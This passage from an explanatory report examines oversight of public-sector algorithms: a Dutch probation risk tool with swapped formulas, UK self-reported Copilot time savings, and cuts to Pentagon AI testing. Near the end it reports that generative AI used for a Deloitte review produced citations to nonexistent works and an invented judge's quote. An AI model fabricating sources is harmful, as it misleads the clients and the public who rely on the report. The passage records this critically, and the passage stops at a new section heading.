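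Officers disagreed with OxRec in 22% of real assessments, and the software put about 21% of the artificial set of combinations in the wrong category. Despite the similar figures, nothing suggests that officers were correcting the software's errors. They may well have overruled correct categories and accepted wrong ones.

Two other sources give more direct evidence of how much the score mattered. In 2021, Chantal van den Berg and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam analysed which factors were most closely associated with officers' final judgements. According to the Inspectorate's account of the results, the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on the judgement of general risk, though the researchers did not consider the score decisive. For the risk of violence, OxRec was the most important factor. In the Inspectorate's interviews, officers said that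 the score counted as much as their own assessment, saved them some thinking and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some also said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could certainly disagree with the score. Five interviews are too few to show how common either attitude was.

None of this measures whether officers corrected wrong scores. Researchers could test that by giving officers the same case files with either correct or deliberately altered scores and comparing their judgements. The service may also have created a rough natural experiment when it repaired the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, a few months before it stopped using OxRec. If officers had been correcting the inflated scores of people outside prison, they should have overruled OxRec with a lower risk rating more often before the repair than after it.

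If the service used OxRec about as often in earlier years as in 2023, officers saw around 300,000 scores from the faulty software over seven years. Individual officers may have corrected many of them, but as far as the inspection shows, their reviews never led anyone to discover that the formulas were the wrong way round.

### The warning, the pause and the missing cases

The Inspectorate warned the three organisations' boards in July 2025. It considered it logical to repair the software as soon as possible, or to suspend OxRec if a quick repair was impossible. It did not insist, because the service had said that suspending OxRec would seriously disrupt its work. The service repaired the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out.

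The MP Struijs asked why this had taken so long. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), Van Bruggen answered that many officers needed new working arrangements and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible. A service that produces tens of thousands of assessments a year does need some preparation, but the replacement is modest. According to the justice ministry's formal reply, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), officers continue to use the questionnaire and their professional judgement, and a colleague may check the result. It is hard to see why that took seven months, or why the service could not at least have told prosecutors and judges in the meantime to treat the scores with caution.

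Struijs also asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. The government says it cannot know, because advice always rests on human judgement that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. When Coenradie asked whether anyone was known to have demonstrably received a harsher punishment because of algorithmic estimates, Van Bruggen answered no and referred to the same explanation. The government has not looked for such cases and believes it could not find them.

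Nobody can prove what an officer would have written in 2021 had the score been different, but the service could presumably run the corrected formula on the answers from its past assessments. It has that data, since the Inspectorate suggested retraining the model on it. This would replace the 21% with a figure for real people and identify those whose category was wrong. Lawyers or officers could then read the advice and judgments in the most serious cases, such as those where a person went to prison after a score that was too high.

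The service accepted all the recommendations, which include regular validation, checks of the software and a progress report every six months. It has commissioned the data protection assessment that OxRec lacked, and intends to use the tool again once it has made the improvements. The sexual offence tools stayed in use throughout. In March 2026, Van Bruggen expected to report to parliament in the autumn. It is unclear whether officers have started using OxRec again since then.

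### Neighbourhood and income

In 2020, van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. Some Dutch neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so a penalty for living in one can fall more heavily on ethnic minorities even though the formula does not include ethnicity. The probation service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister at the time said that the score reflected socio-economic status. Neither explained why the score could not also act as a stand-in for ethnicity.

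The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Under its framework, an agency may use them for profiling only if it shows, among other things, that they make the predictions substantially better, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The Inspectorate found that the service had not met these conditions and concluded that the current use of OxRec was prohibited. The service had never tested the model without the two inputs. It had argued that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted chance by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. If that is right, the score usually does little harm to any one person, but there is also little reason to keep it.

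State Secretary Van Bruggen was more guarded in answering Coenradie, saying that the two inputs could possibly lead to indirect discrimination and that the service was investigating. The service would remove them only if the distinction they made was unjustified. Coenradie raised the concern that ignoring factors related to reoffending would make the estimates less realistic, and Van Bruggen agreed that this risk existed. Both concerns are reasonable, and weighing them requires calculating how much accuracy OxRec loses without each input. Nobody has published that calculation or measured whether people with a migration background received higher scores. The Inspectorate established that the service had failed to justify a legally risky choice, but did not prove that the results were discriminatory.

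### Whether an old statistical model is AI

The probation service told the inspectors that OxRec was not AI because it did not continuously teach itself. It had therefore done nothing to prepare for the EU AI Act. The Inspectorate disagreed, and it has the better reading of the Act's definition. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. These systems "may" adapt after deployment, but they don't have to. In the Inspectorate's view, OxRec is a simple form of machine learning and meets the requirement to infer, because an algorithm derived its weights from examples of people who did or did not reoffend.

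On this view, the three sexual offence tools are not AI because people devised their scoring rules, so the Act's duties would apply to OxRec but not to them. For example, a man gets a point for each of several facts, and the total determines his category. The distinction is legally clear but a poor guide to risk. Nobody seems to have validated two of the three tools on Dutch offenders. Officers see the points for each question and the resulting label, but not the percentage chance of reoffending. "High" on one of the tools can mean a 20% chance, while on OxRec's general scale it means more than 50%.

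The Act bans systems that predict solely from profiling whether a person will commit a crime. The Inspectorate thought that OxRec fitted this description at first sight, but that it escaped the ban because an officer makes the final assessment using other information too. It therefore classed OxRec as high-risk, which means that most of the duties apply to this existing system from August 2030. The legal position depends partly on whether officers actually exercise their own judgement, and the same inspectors had doubts about that. The ministry has not accepted or rejected the Inspectorate's reading and says that the probation service is studying whether the Act applies.

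### A police system with better controls and no results

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined a police algorithm called iTrechter in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026). The system searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns that police associate with particular crimes. When a vehicle on a motorway fits one of these patterns, the system produces a "hit" and officers decide whether to act on it. A hit alone does not entitle them to use police powers.

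The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor must approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile may run for more than a year. Officers who use the profiles often discuss them with the people who build them, and correct mistakes quickly. OxRec had nothing like this routine. But the police, like the probation service, had not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires, and their approval procedure did not cover indirect discrimination. The software is so outdated that it could fail beyond repair, and the police have been planning to replace it for five years.

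The Court of Audit found that the police do not track what hits from applications like iTrechter lead to, although the police call these applications very valuable. Without such records, the police cannot tell how many hits officers follow up, how many of those follow-ups produce a result, or how often a hit leads officers to stop someone who has done nothing wrong.

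## Who tested the claim that Copilot saves civil servants time

UK ministers say that Microsoft 365 Copilot saves civil servants 26 minutes a day. That figure is an average of users' own guesses, and two departments that studied their staff more closely got less certain results.

Copilot is a generative AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches files the user has permission to open. The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran a trial in late 2024 in which 20,000 staff in 12 organisations had licences, and reported on it in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The trial was part of a drive to get the public sector using AI, so GDS was evaluating a technology it was also promoting.

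Two of the 12 organisations published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the cross-government trial, according to Thomas and Woolgar's *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025), and published its results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions published *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* in January 2026. It is the only one of the three evaluations with a large comparison group.

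| | Cross-government trial | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Who got them | Varied by department | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues |
| Main data | 7,115 survey replies | 300 one-week diaries | Survey replies from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Comparison group | None | A handful of staff in interviews and observed tasks | The 2,535 non-users |
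| How they measured time | Users' estimates | Users' estimates, plus 11 observed sessions | Users' and non-users' estimates |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | Small savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes saved a day |

### Where the 26 minutes came from

Near the end of the trial, GDS asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS replaced each band with its midpoint, cautiously counted the top band as 60 minutes, and took the average. But nobody timed any work, and users had no way to check their guesses about how long a report would have taken without Copilot.

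In the GDS survey, 82% of respondents did not want to go back to working without Copilot, which gave them a reason to overstate the time it saved. Analysts at the Department for Work and Pensions later warned that people hoping to keep their licences might do this.

Keen users seem to have been more likely to reply. Only 2% of respondents said they had never used Copilot, but usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those licence holders saved no time and the rest saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes.

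*Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, a UK government press release of 2 June 2025, converted the 26 minutes a day into the equivalent of 1,130 people working for a full year. The figure can be reconstructed from the daily saving, which adds up to about 13 working days a year, or 260,000 days for 20,000 people. Dividing that by a working year of about 230 days gives 1,130. A note to editors described the savings as averaged across all 20,000 participants, but only 7,115 had answered the survey. The other 12,885 surely saved some time, but nobody knows how much, and if they saved none, the total would be equivalent to about 400 people.

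The government also quoted a work coach (an official who advises jobseekers) who was "involved in the trial" and had used Copilot to help a customer's small business. According to the Department for Work and Pensions, frontline staff such as those in jobcentres had no access to Copilot during its trial. The coach may have held a head-office post, or may have used the free version that all the department's staff received in April 2025, which the trial did not test.

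GDS told readers that the savings were self-reported and that it could not establish how people had spent the time they saved. But most of the limitations it listed, such as the Christmas holidays and staff being too busy to learn the tool, were reasons why people might have used Copilot less than they could have. It did not list the lack of a comparison group.

### Diaries and observed tasks

The Department for Business and Trade asked its Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task without a licence. If either answer was no, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss.

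If an official spends half an hour generating a picture for a briefing that would otherwise have had none, the department counts that half hour as lost, even if she believes Copilot saved her two hours of drawing. On average, this adjustment turned an apparent saving of 1.5 hours per image task into a loss of half an hour. It cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, but the saving on drafting documents only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The method may be too harsh, since some of the extra work was presumably worth doing.

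The department then watched 11 people do set exercises, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst graded the results out of five without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes on average, against 42 for the others, and did it better. They also made slides faster, in 11 minutes instead of 18 and a half, but scored 1.5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. In Excel they were both slower and less accurate. Only two or three people in each group did each exercise, so one unusually skilled person could have changed any of these results.

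Counting minutes leaves out the accuracy and quality of the work, as the slides exercise shows. In its own test, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) measured productivity by dividing a task's score by the minutes it took. Applied to the department's combined accuracy and quality marks, this method gives Copilot users 0.23 points a minute on the slides and the others 0.38, even though Copilot cut the time by 42%. This measure is also crude, because it treats half the score in half the time as equal to the full score in the full time.

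The department concluded that the observed sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, which suggested that bias had little effect on the reported savings. Eleven people are too few to support that conclusion, and the two methods conflicted on data analysis, where diarists reported saving time but observers recorded a loss. 22% of diarists said they had noticed hallucinations in Copilot's output. A mistake that nobody notices can do harm that far outweighs the time saved, as when a fictitious football match from Copilot reached a West Midlands Police intelligence briefing.

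### Whether the two evaluations disagree

Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported the department's findings under a headline containing the words "no productivity improvement". The department itself concluded only that it had found no robust evidence that the time savings led to higher productivity. Measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the department had collected little data on it. Six colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it, but they could easily have missed one, since 26 minutes is only about 6% of a working day.

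The two evaluations found more similar time savings than the headlines suggest. Multiplying the department's adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of times diarists reported it gives roughly 610 hours for 300 people in one week, or about 25 minutes per person per working day. Without the adjustments, the figure would have been about 55 minutes. The department warns that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments, and the near match with GDS's 26 minutes may be partly luck. Still, its diarists do not seem to have found Copilot much less useful than the people GDS surveyed did.

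The diarists may not have been typical. About 35% of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with 18% of the people who received a licence at random. Licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each in 63 working days, or 1.14 a day, according to Microsoft's dashboard. At that rate, saving 26 minutes a day would require each action to save about 23 minutes. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but in the observed sessions people took about seven and a half minutes to write an email with or without Copilot.

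The evaluations reached different conclusions mainly because GDS measured only how much time people thought they had saved, while the Department for Business and Trade also looked at whether the saved time led to any results.

### A comparison with people who had no Copilot

The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed Copilot users and a random sample of other staff with a similar mix of grades and business areas. It compared how long the two groups said they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The analysts chose their main statistical model in advance, which stopped them from picking the most flattering one afterwards.

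The resulting 19 minutes is a different quantity from the 26-minute figure, not a more rigorous version of it. It is the average of eight separate estimates, which range from 9 minutes for transcribing or summarising meetings to 26 for searching. The estimates add up to 155 minutes, or about a third of the working day, which is hard to believe, especially as only 30% of the same users said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The survey answers are probably a poor guide to how long people spent on each task.

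The result also depends heavily on one statistical adjustment. The plain difference between users and non-users was 10 minutes. Allowing for grade, age, job and similar characteristics raised it to 11 or 12, and allowing for interest in AI raised it to 19. The department's explanation is that AI enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like to experiment or polish their emails, so a simple comparison hides some of the saving. This is possible, but the department measured interest by asking people in early 2025 how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot. Users who had come to like it may have remembered being keener than they were, which would make the adjustment unreliable. The department acknowledges this problem, but its summary gives only the 19-minute figure.

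Civil Service World's *Copilot trial* reported the response of Darren Hardman, Microsoft's UK chief executive, that Copilot "turns minutes saved into impact delivered". The evidence for this is that 89% of the users who reported saving time said they had spent it on other work tasks, but nobody measured what those tasks produced.

The Department for Business and Trade could have run a fairer test because it had already given about 300 licences to people it chose at random. It could have compared their output and errors over three months with those of similar colleagues not selected in the draw, so the result would not have depended on who was enthusiastic about Copilot.

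People who know the weakness of self-reports may give lower estimates. When METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed people about how much AI had increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that they had in mind earlier findings of a gap between perceived and actual gains. The survey also suggests that the British figures may be out of date. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. Those are guesses too, but AI tools have improved a great deal since 2024, and a new trial could well find larger savings.

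### From minutes to money

The national saving is the time each person saves per day multiplied by the number of staff, the number of working days and the hourly cost of employing someone. If 500,000 civil servants each saved 26 minutes a day for 225 days a year, each would save 97.5 hours. Together they would save almost 49 million hours, worth about £1.2 billion at £25 an hour.

| Assumption changed, one after another | Yearly value |
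|---|---|
| Everyone saves 26 minutes and uses all of it productively | £1.22 billion |
| Typical staff save half as much as the people in the trial | £610 million |
| A fifth of staff do not use Copilot | £490 million |
| Half of the saved time goes into core work | £240 million |

The last figure is about £490 per person, from which the government has to pay for licences, training and support. The discount for typical staff is a guess, because nobody has measured it. The share of non-users comes from the GDS trial.

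Westminster Brief's *Civil Service* records a House of Lords exchange in which a speaker defending the government conceded to a sceptical peer that "time saving is not productivity". He added that, according to studies of businesses, about half of the saved time goes on core tasks. He also argued that tools built for specific jobs save much more time than a general assistant like Copilot. That may be true, and it is a reason to test those tools, but it doesn't support the 26-minute figure for Copilot.

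Multiplying the time saved by pay also makes the result look like money that the Treasury could spend elsewhere. A department's wage bill falls only if it employs fewer people. Otherwise the benefit is more or better work. That is hard to price because public value is difficult to define, as Parker (2026) points out in *Measuring up*. Some of the time does not go into work at all. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned training sessions and lunchtime walks, which may be good for them but do not save the department £25 an hour.

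### How £45 billion became a saving

Ministers often mention the Copilot trial alongside a much larger figure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that "full potential digitisation" of the public sector could bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. In an answer to a peer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), the government described this as a "bottom-up analysis". It attributed £36 billion to automating routine tasks, about £6 billion to reducing fraud and error, and about £4 billion to moving services to cheaper online channels.

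The Copilot trial cannot have been the published basis for this estimate, because GDS released its results more than four months later. The trial's reported saving of 26 minutes a day would also have been too small to account for it. Even if all of the roughly six million public sector workers saved that much time, the total would be less than £15 billion at £25 an hour, and many of them are nurses, teachers or police officers who spend much of the day away from a computer. Most of the £36 billion would have to come from automation that the trial did not test.

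The £45 billion figure was an estimate of what complete digitisation might be worth, including benefits that would never show up in a budget, but the government soon dropped these qualifications. In its January 2025 announcement, the UK government told the public that services were "missing out on £45 billion in productivity savings". Dunton (2025) reported in *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the sum a "jackpot". In March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said in a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons that "we can make massive savings, £45 billion savings in efficiency". By June, the press release on the Copilot trial presented the 26 minutes as part of the government's effort to achieve "£45 billion in savings".

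### Parliament asks for the calculation

In December 2025, a few months after the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation came out, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan was still citing the 26-minute figure to parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine whether departments spend money well, had already looked at AI more generally in its inquiry *Use of AI in Government* (2024), which ended with a report in March 2025. A year later, the committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, questioned the time savings in the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), a letter to Catherine Little, the civil service's chief operating officer. He asked how the government had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes, and guessed that it was an average of self-reported savings that might not be representative.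 He also asked how time savings would benefit the public sector, and whether those benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security.

His guess was right, and GDS had published the method nine months earlier. Little had written to him about AI's potential to raise productivity, yet he still had to ask where the number came from. Weak claims about what AI can do often survive this way, because people repeat the figure without the caveats in the original report.

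The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from Permanent Secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records that the department replied on 23 March, the deadline Clifton-Brown had set. Clifton-Brown had also copied his letter to the head of the National Audit Office, the UK's audit institution. Its auditors could compare what departments spend on Copilot with what their staff produce, if the departments have measured output. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which can publicly challenge misleading official figures, could ask why the government described the answers of 7,115 people as an average across 20,000. Clifton-Brown cited no finding by either body on the 26 minutes, and the fact that he had to ask suggests he had none. Departmental analysts, who work for the organisations that were buying Copilot, produced the new measurements.

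A second group of MPs, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, criticised the £45 billion figure more bluntly. Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a summary of the committee's June 2026 report, lists the "unsupported" productivity claims as an example of hype that obstructs digital reform. The committee wanted GDS to publish a framework for judging what digital spending achieves, and departments to report against it every year. To write those reports, someone would at least have to compare promised savings with later results.

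The government's record on the earlier AI recommendations is not encouraging. It responded formally in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the Public Accounts Committee in May 2026 that most of the deadlines had slipped from early 2026 to the autumn or later. The department blamed a shortage of resources and the difficulty of embedding the work across government.

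That summer a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, confirmed that he would break up the department that had published both the £45 billion and 26-minute figures. *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) reported that its responsibilities were going to several other departments, including an enlarged business department. MPs who still want to see the calculations will first have to find out which minister is now responsible for them.

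## Who tests the AI the US military buys

The British departments that bought Copilot also measured how well it worked. In 1983, Congress decided that it could not rely on buyers to test major American weapons, and created a test office that reports to the defence secretary and Congress rather than to the armed services. Much military AI never reaches that office, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut the office's civilian posts by about three-quarters.

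The Department of Defense had 378 known uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*. Officials thought the real number was probably higher. One of the best-known systems, Maven, picks out objects in images and video so that commanders can find them and analysts can look at anything unusual.

### From the sales pitch to the battlefield

Suppose a company says its software finds 95% of the armoured vehicles in drone video. The contract should turn this claim into a testable requirement, such as finding 95% of vehicles from three kilometres away in daylight, with no more than one false alarm an hour. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the software meets the requirement, perhaps by running it on thousands of recorded images.

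In operational testing, ordinary troops use the software in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage, which may include dust, camouflage nets, a poor radio link and an opponent trying to fool the system. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that the aim is to learn whether a weapon is useful in combat, not only whether it meets its specifications. For example, a crew that gets too many false alarms may switch the software off, which engineers would not discover by testing it on recorded images.

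Field tests are expensive, so they tend to be small. If the software finds 19 of 20 vehicles in an exercise, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. A buyer needs both the engineers' test, which is more precise, and the troops' test, which is more realistic. Somebody also has to keep testing the software after it enters service, because its accuracy can fall when an enemy changes camouflage or the company updates the model.

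| Stage | Who is responsible | Independence from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Contract requirements | The programme office (the team buying the system) and its contracting officers | None |
| Developmental testing | The programme office and the contractor, under policy set by the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Little |
| Operational testing | The service's own test agency, overseen in major programmes by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | The agency is separate from the programme but belongs to the service that wants the weapon. DOT&E is outside the services |
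| Monitoring in use | The service or agency using the system, with guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Little |

For major programmes, federal law also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test, except in jobs they would do in combat.

The CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, used to report to the deputy defence secretary. In August 2025 the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to help drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The same senior official therefore oversees AI adoption, the guidance on using AI responsibly and the policy on developmental testing. These aims can be compatible, since troops are unlikely to use software they distrust, but they conflict when a test shows that a system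 isn't ready. No one in that chain of command is independent of the push for adoption.

Testers can help more if they join a programme early enough to point out requirements that can't be measured as written. In December 2025, GAO found that the policies governing most weapons spending largely failed to provide for this early involvement. It made 13 recommendations on test policy. The department agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. None had led to action by August 2026, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

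### Buyers who cannot judge the proposal

Before anyone can test a supplier's claim, an official has to understand it well enough to write a requirement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Department of Defense, two other departments and the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's buying. Some officials said they struggled to get data scientists and other technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Without such help, a buyer may read that software detects "95% of vehicles" and not think to ask which vehicles, in what weather, or whether the company tested the software on the same images it had used for training.

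Officials also found the costs of AI hard to understand. Some agencies buy AI as a service, in which the supplier continuously provides the system's outputs instead of handing over a finished product. This probably makes the total cost harder to predict. It can also make a test less useful, because the supplier may replace the model afterwards.

In some cases, companies offered AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. An official who writes a requirement after hearing the sales pitch may well describe what the product already does.

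Agencies could at least learn from each other's contracts, including which terms secured the right to data or to proper testing. The White House budget office wants them to share this knowledge in an online repository. But none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, and officials at all four said they were not prepared to share any because their agencies' policies did not require collecting them. One of the four, the General Services Administration, runs the repository. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies.

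The Pentagon has also been slow to write its own guidance. In May 2025, a decision aid for officials acquiring AI was still a draft under internal review.

### Ten uses of AI

GAO's October review looked at individual systems, surveying ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, and the Special Operations and Cyber commands. These uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

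The department has six "Responsible AI" tenets, on subjects such as governance and the AI workforce. Four of the ten respondents said no requirement for their system matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks.

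The tenets are broad, so a system with no matching requirement could still have had to meet a demanding accuracy target. But testers mostly check what the requirements list, and suppliers have little reason to provide anything else. The three who were unsure about monitoring may have been describing systems years from use, or may have been the wrong people to ask. If the systems were close to deployment, though, somebody should already have decided who would monitor them and funded that work.

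GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are across the department. The survey also found some progress, as nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, so its results predate Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which called for an "AI first" force and set new timelines for AI development.

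The department had created a central council where the components could help each other with such problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and AI office officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have eased difficulties they had during that period. The AI office's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to support this work, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

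GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations, but GAO gives no completion date. AI office officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring, so it is unclear what the department has agreed to do about them. The department has also left similar earlier recommendations unfinished. In September 2025, GAO was still waiting for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. GAO therefore suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations.

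Hegseth's strategy also changed the department's definition of Responsible AI to include using models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. That rule covers who decides what the military may do with AI, but it provides no evidence of whether a model works. A critic named Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, objected to combining "any lawful use" contracts with the AI office's power to order the release of data. Dalton asked who is responsible if someone misuses AI trained on intelligence data: the agency that produced the data, the AI office that released it or the contractor that used it. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and the department could settle it in advance by stating in the contract who is responsible.

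### The cuts to the test office

DOT&E is the only body in this chain that is both outside the armed services and required by law to report to Congress. Congress created it because the services were failing to test weapons adequately and legislators were not getting the information they needed.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and put its senior civilian leaders on leave. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

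A smaller office is a reasonable idea because the services already have their own test agencies, a second set of reviewers can duplicate their work, and troops can also die when a useful weapon arrives late. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the memo did not identify the redundant functions or show how the savings were calculated. Congress then told the office to report within 60 days on how the changes had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

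GAO published its own review of the cuts, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), on 30 June. According to the findings quoted by Warren's office, the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. GAO noted that several factors had shortened the list, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole reduction.

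The remaining staff took on programmes in fields they did not know well. They also lacked access to the central store of test data for about two months, because Hegseth had ended support from the contractor managing it. GAO concluded that the changes increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not report that any weapon had failed as a result, but undocumented shortfalls would be hard for auditors to find.

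Warren and Donald Norcross, Democrats on the Senate and House armed services committees, have been the most persistent critics. In October 2025 they called the weakening of the office "dangerous" and said it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). That figure is the spending they think will get less scrutiny, not an estimate of how much the Pentagon will waste. Neither side has published a calculation that would allow comparison with the $300 million.

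Even at full strength, the office would have missed much of the military's AI. The law requires it to oversee major programmes, which mostly qualify because of their cost. Software that sorts drone video costs far less than a fighter jet, though it may influence whom the military attacks. The office's formal mandate also doesn't cover the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast track for prototypes and quick purchases. In February 2026, about 15 of 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's oversight list. GAO reported concerns that the services might be using this route to avoid operational testing, and asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of it.

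### What secrecy hides, and from whom

The public has few ways to check any of this. The Department of Defense is exempt from the rule that makes civilian agencies report their uses of AI in public inventories. Some test results are also classified, with good reason, since an enemy who knew when a system fails could exploit that.

The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, had put unclassified annual reports on its website for 25 years. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, quotes the department as calling this a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. According to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), the specific fear was that adversaries would use AI to analyse the reports.

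That is a plausible concern about future reports, because many harmless details can together reveal a weakness. It is a poor reason to hide old reports, which any competent foreign intelligence service has presumably already copied. POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still reach them on the website on 17 August, and it posted its own copies. The law also requires an annual report that is unclassified and can be distributed without restriction, so the removal appears illegal to POGO.

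Military and commercial secrecy also hinder the department's own checks. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The reorganisation left DOT&E's staff with less access to the secure rooms needed for classified work. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Dutch inspectors discovered the swapped formulas in OxRec because they could read the source code. A military tester may be unable to inspect a supplier's model in that way, even with every security clearance.

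Congressional committees can see much more than the public. They can receive classified reports and private briefings, and GAO briefed their staff on the test office in May 2026, before publishing its review. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, but Warren and Norcross say the department is not complying. In August they sent Hegseth 26 questions, including who had calculated the $300 million and what role Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, had played. Both are in the minority party, so they need support from the majority to force him to answer.

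The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified programmes from the inside. In November 2024 the office published a partly redacted *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) governance and acquisition process for AI. But the defence secretary can stop an audit or investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he decides this is necessary to protect national security, a limit most inspectors general do not face. The inspector general must then notify Congress.

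## Deloitte's AI-assisted review of Australian welfare penalties

Civilian government departments often hire consultancies to check their systems independently. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, to review the software that penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's staff used generative AI for parts of the review. Their report cited books and articles that do not exist and attributed an invented passage to a judge.

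### Software that stops payments

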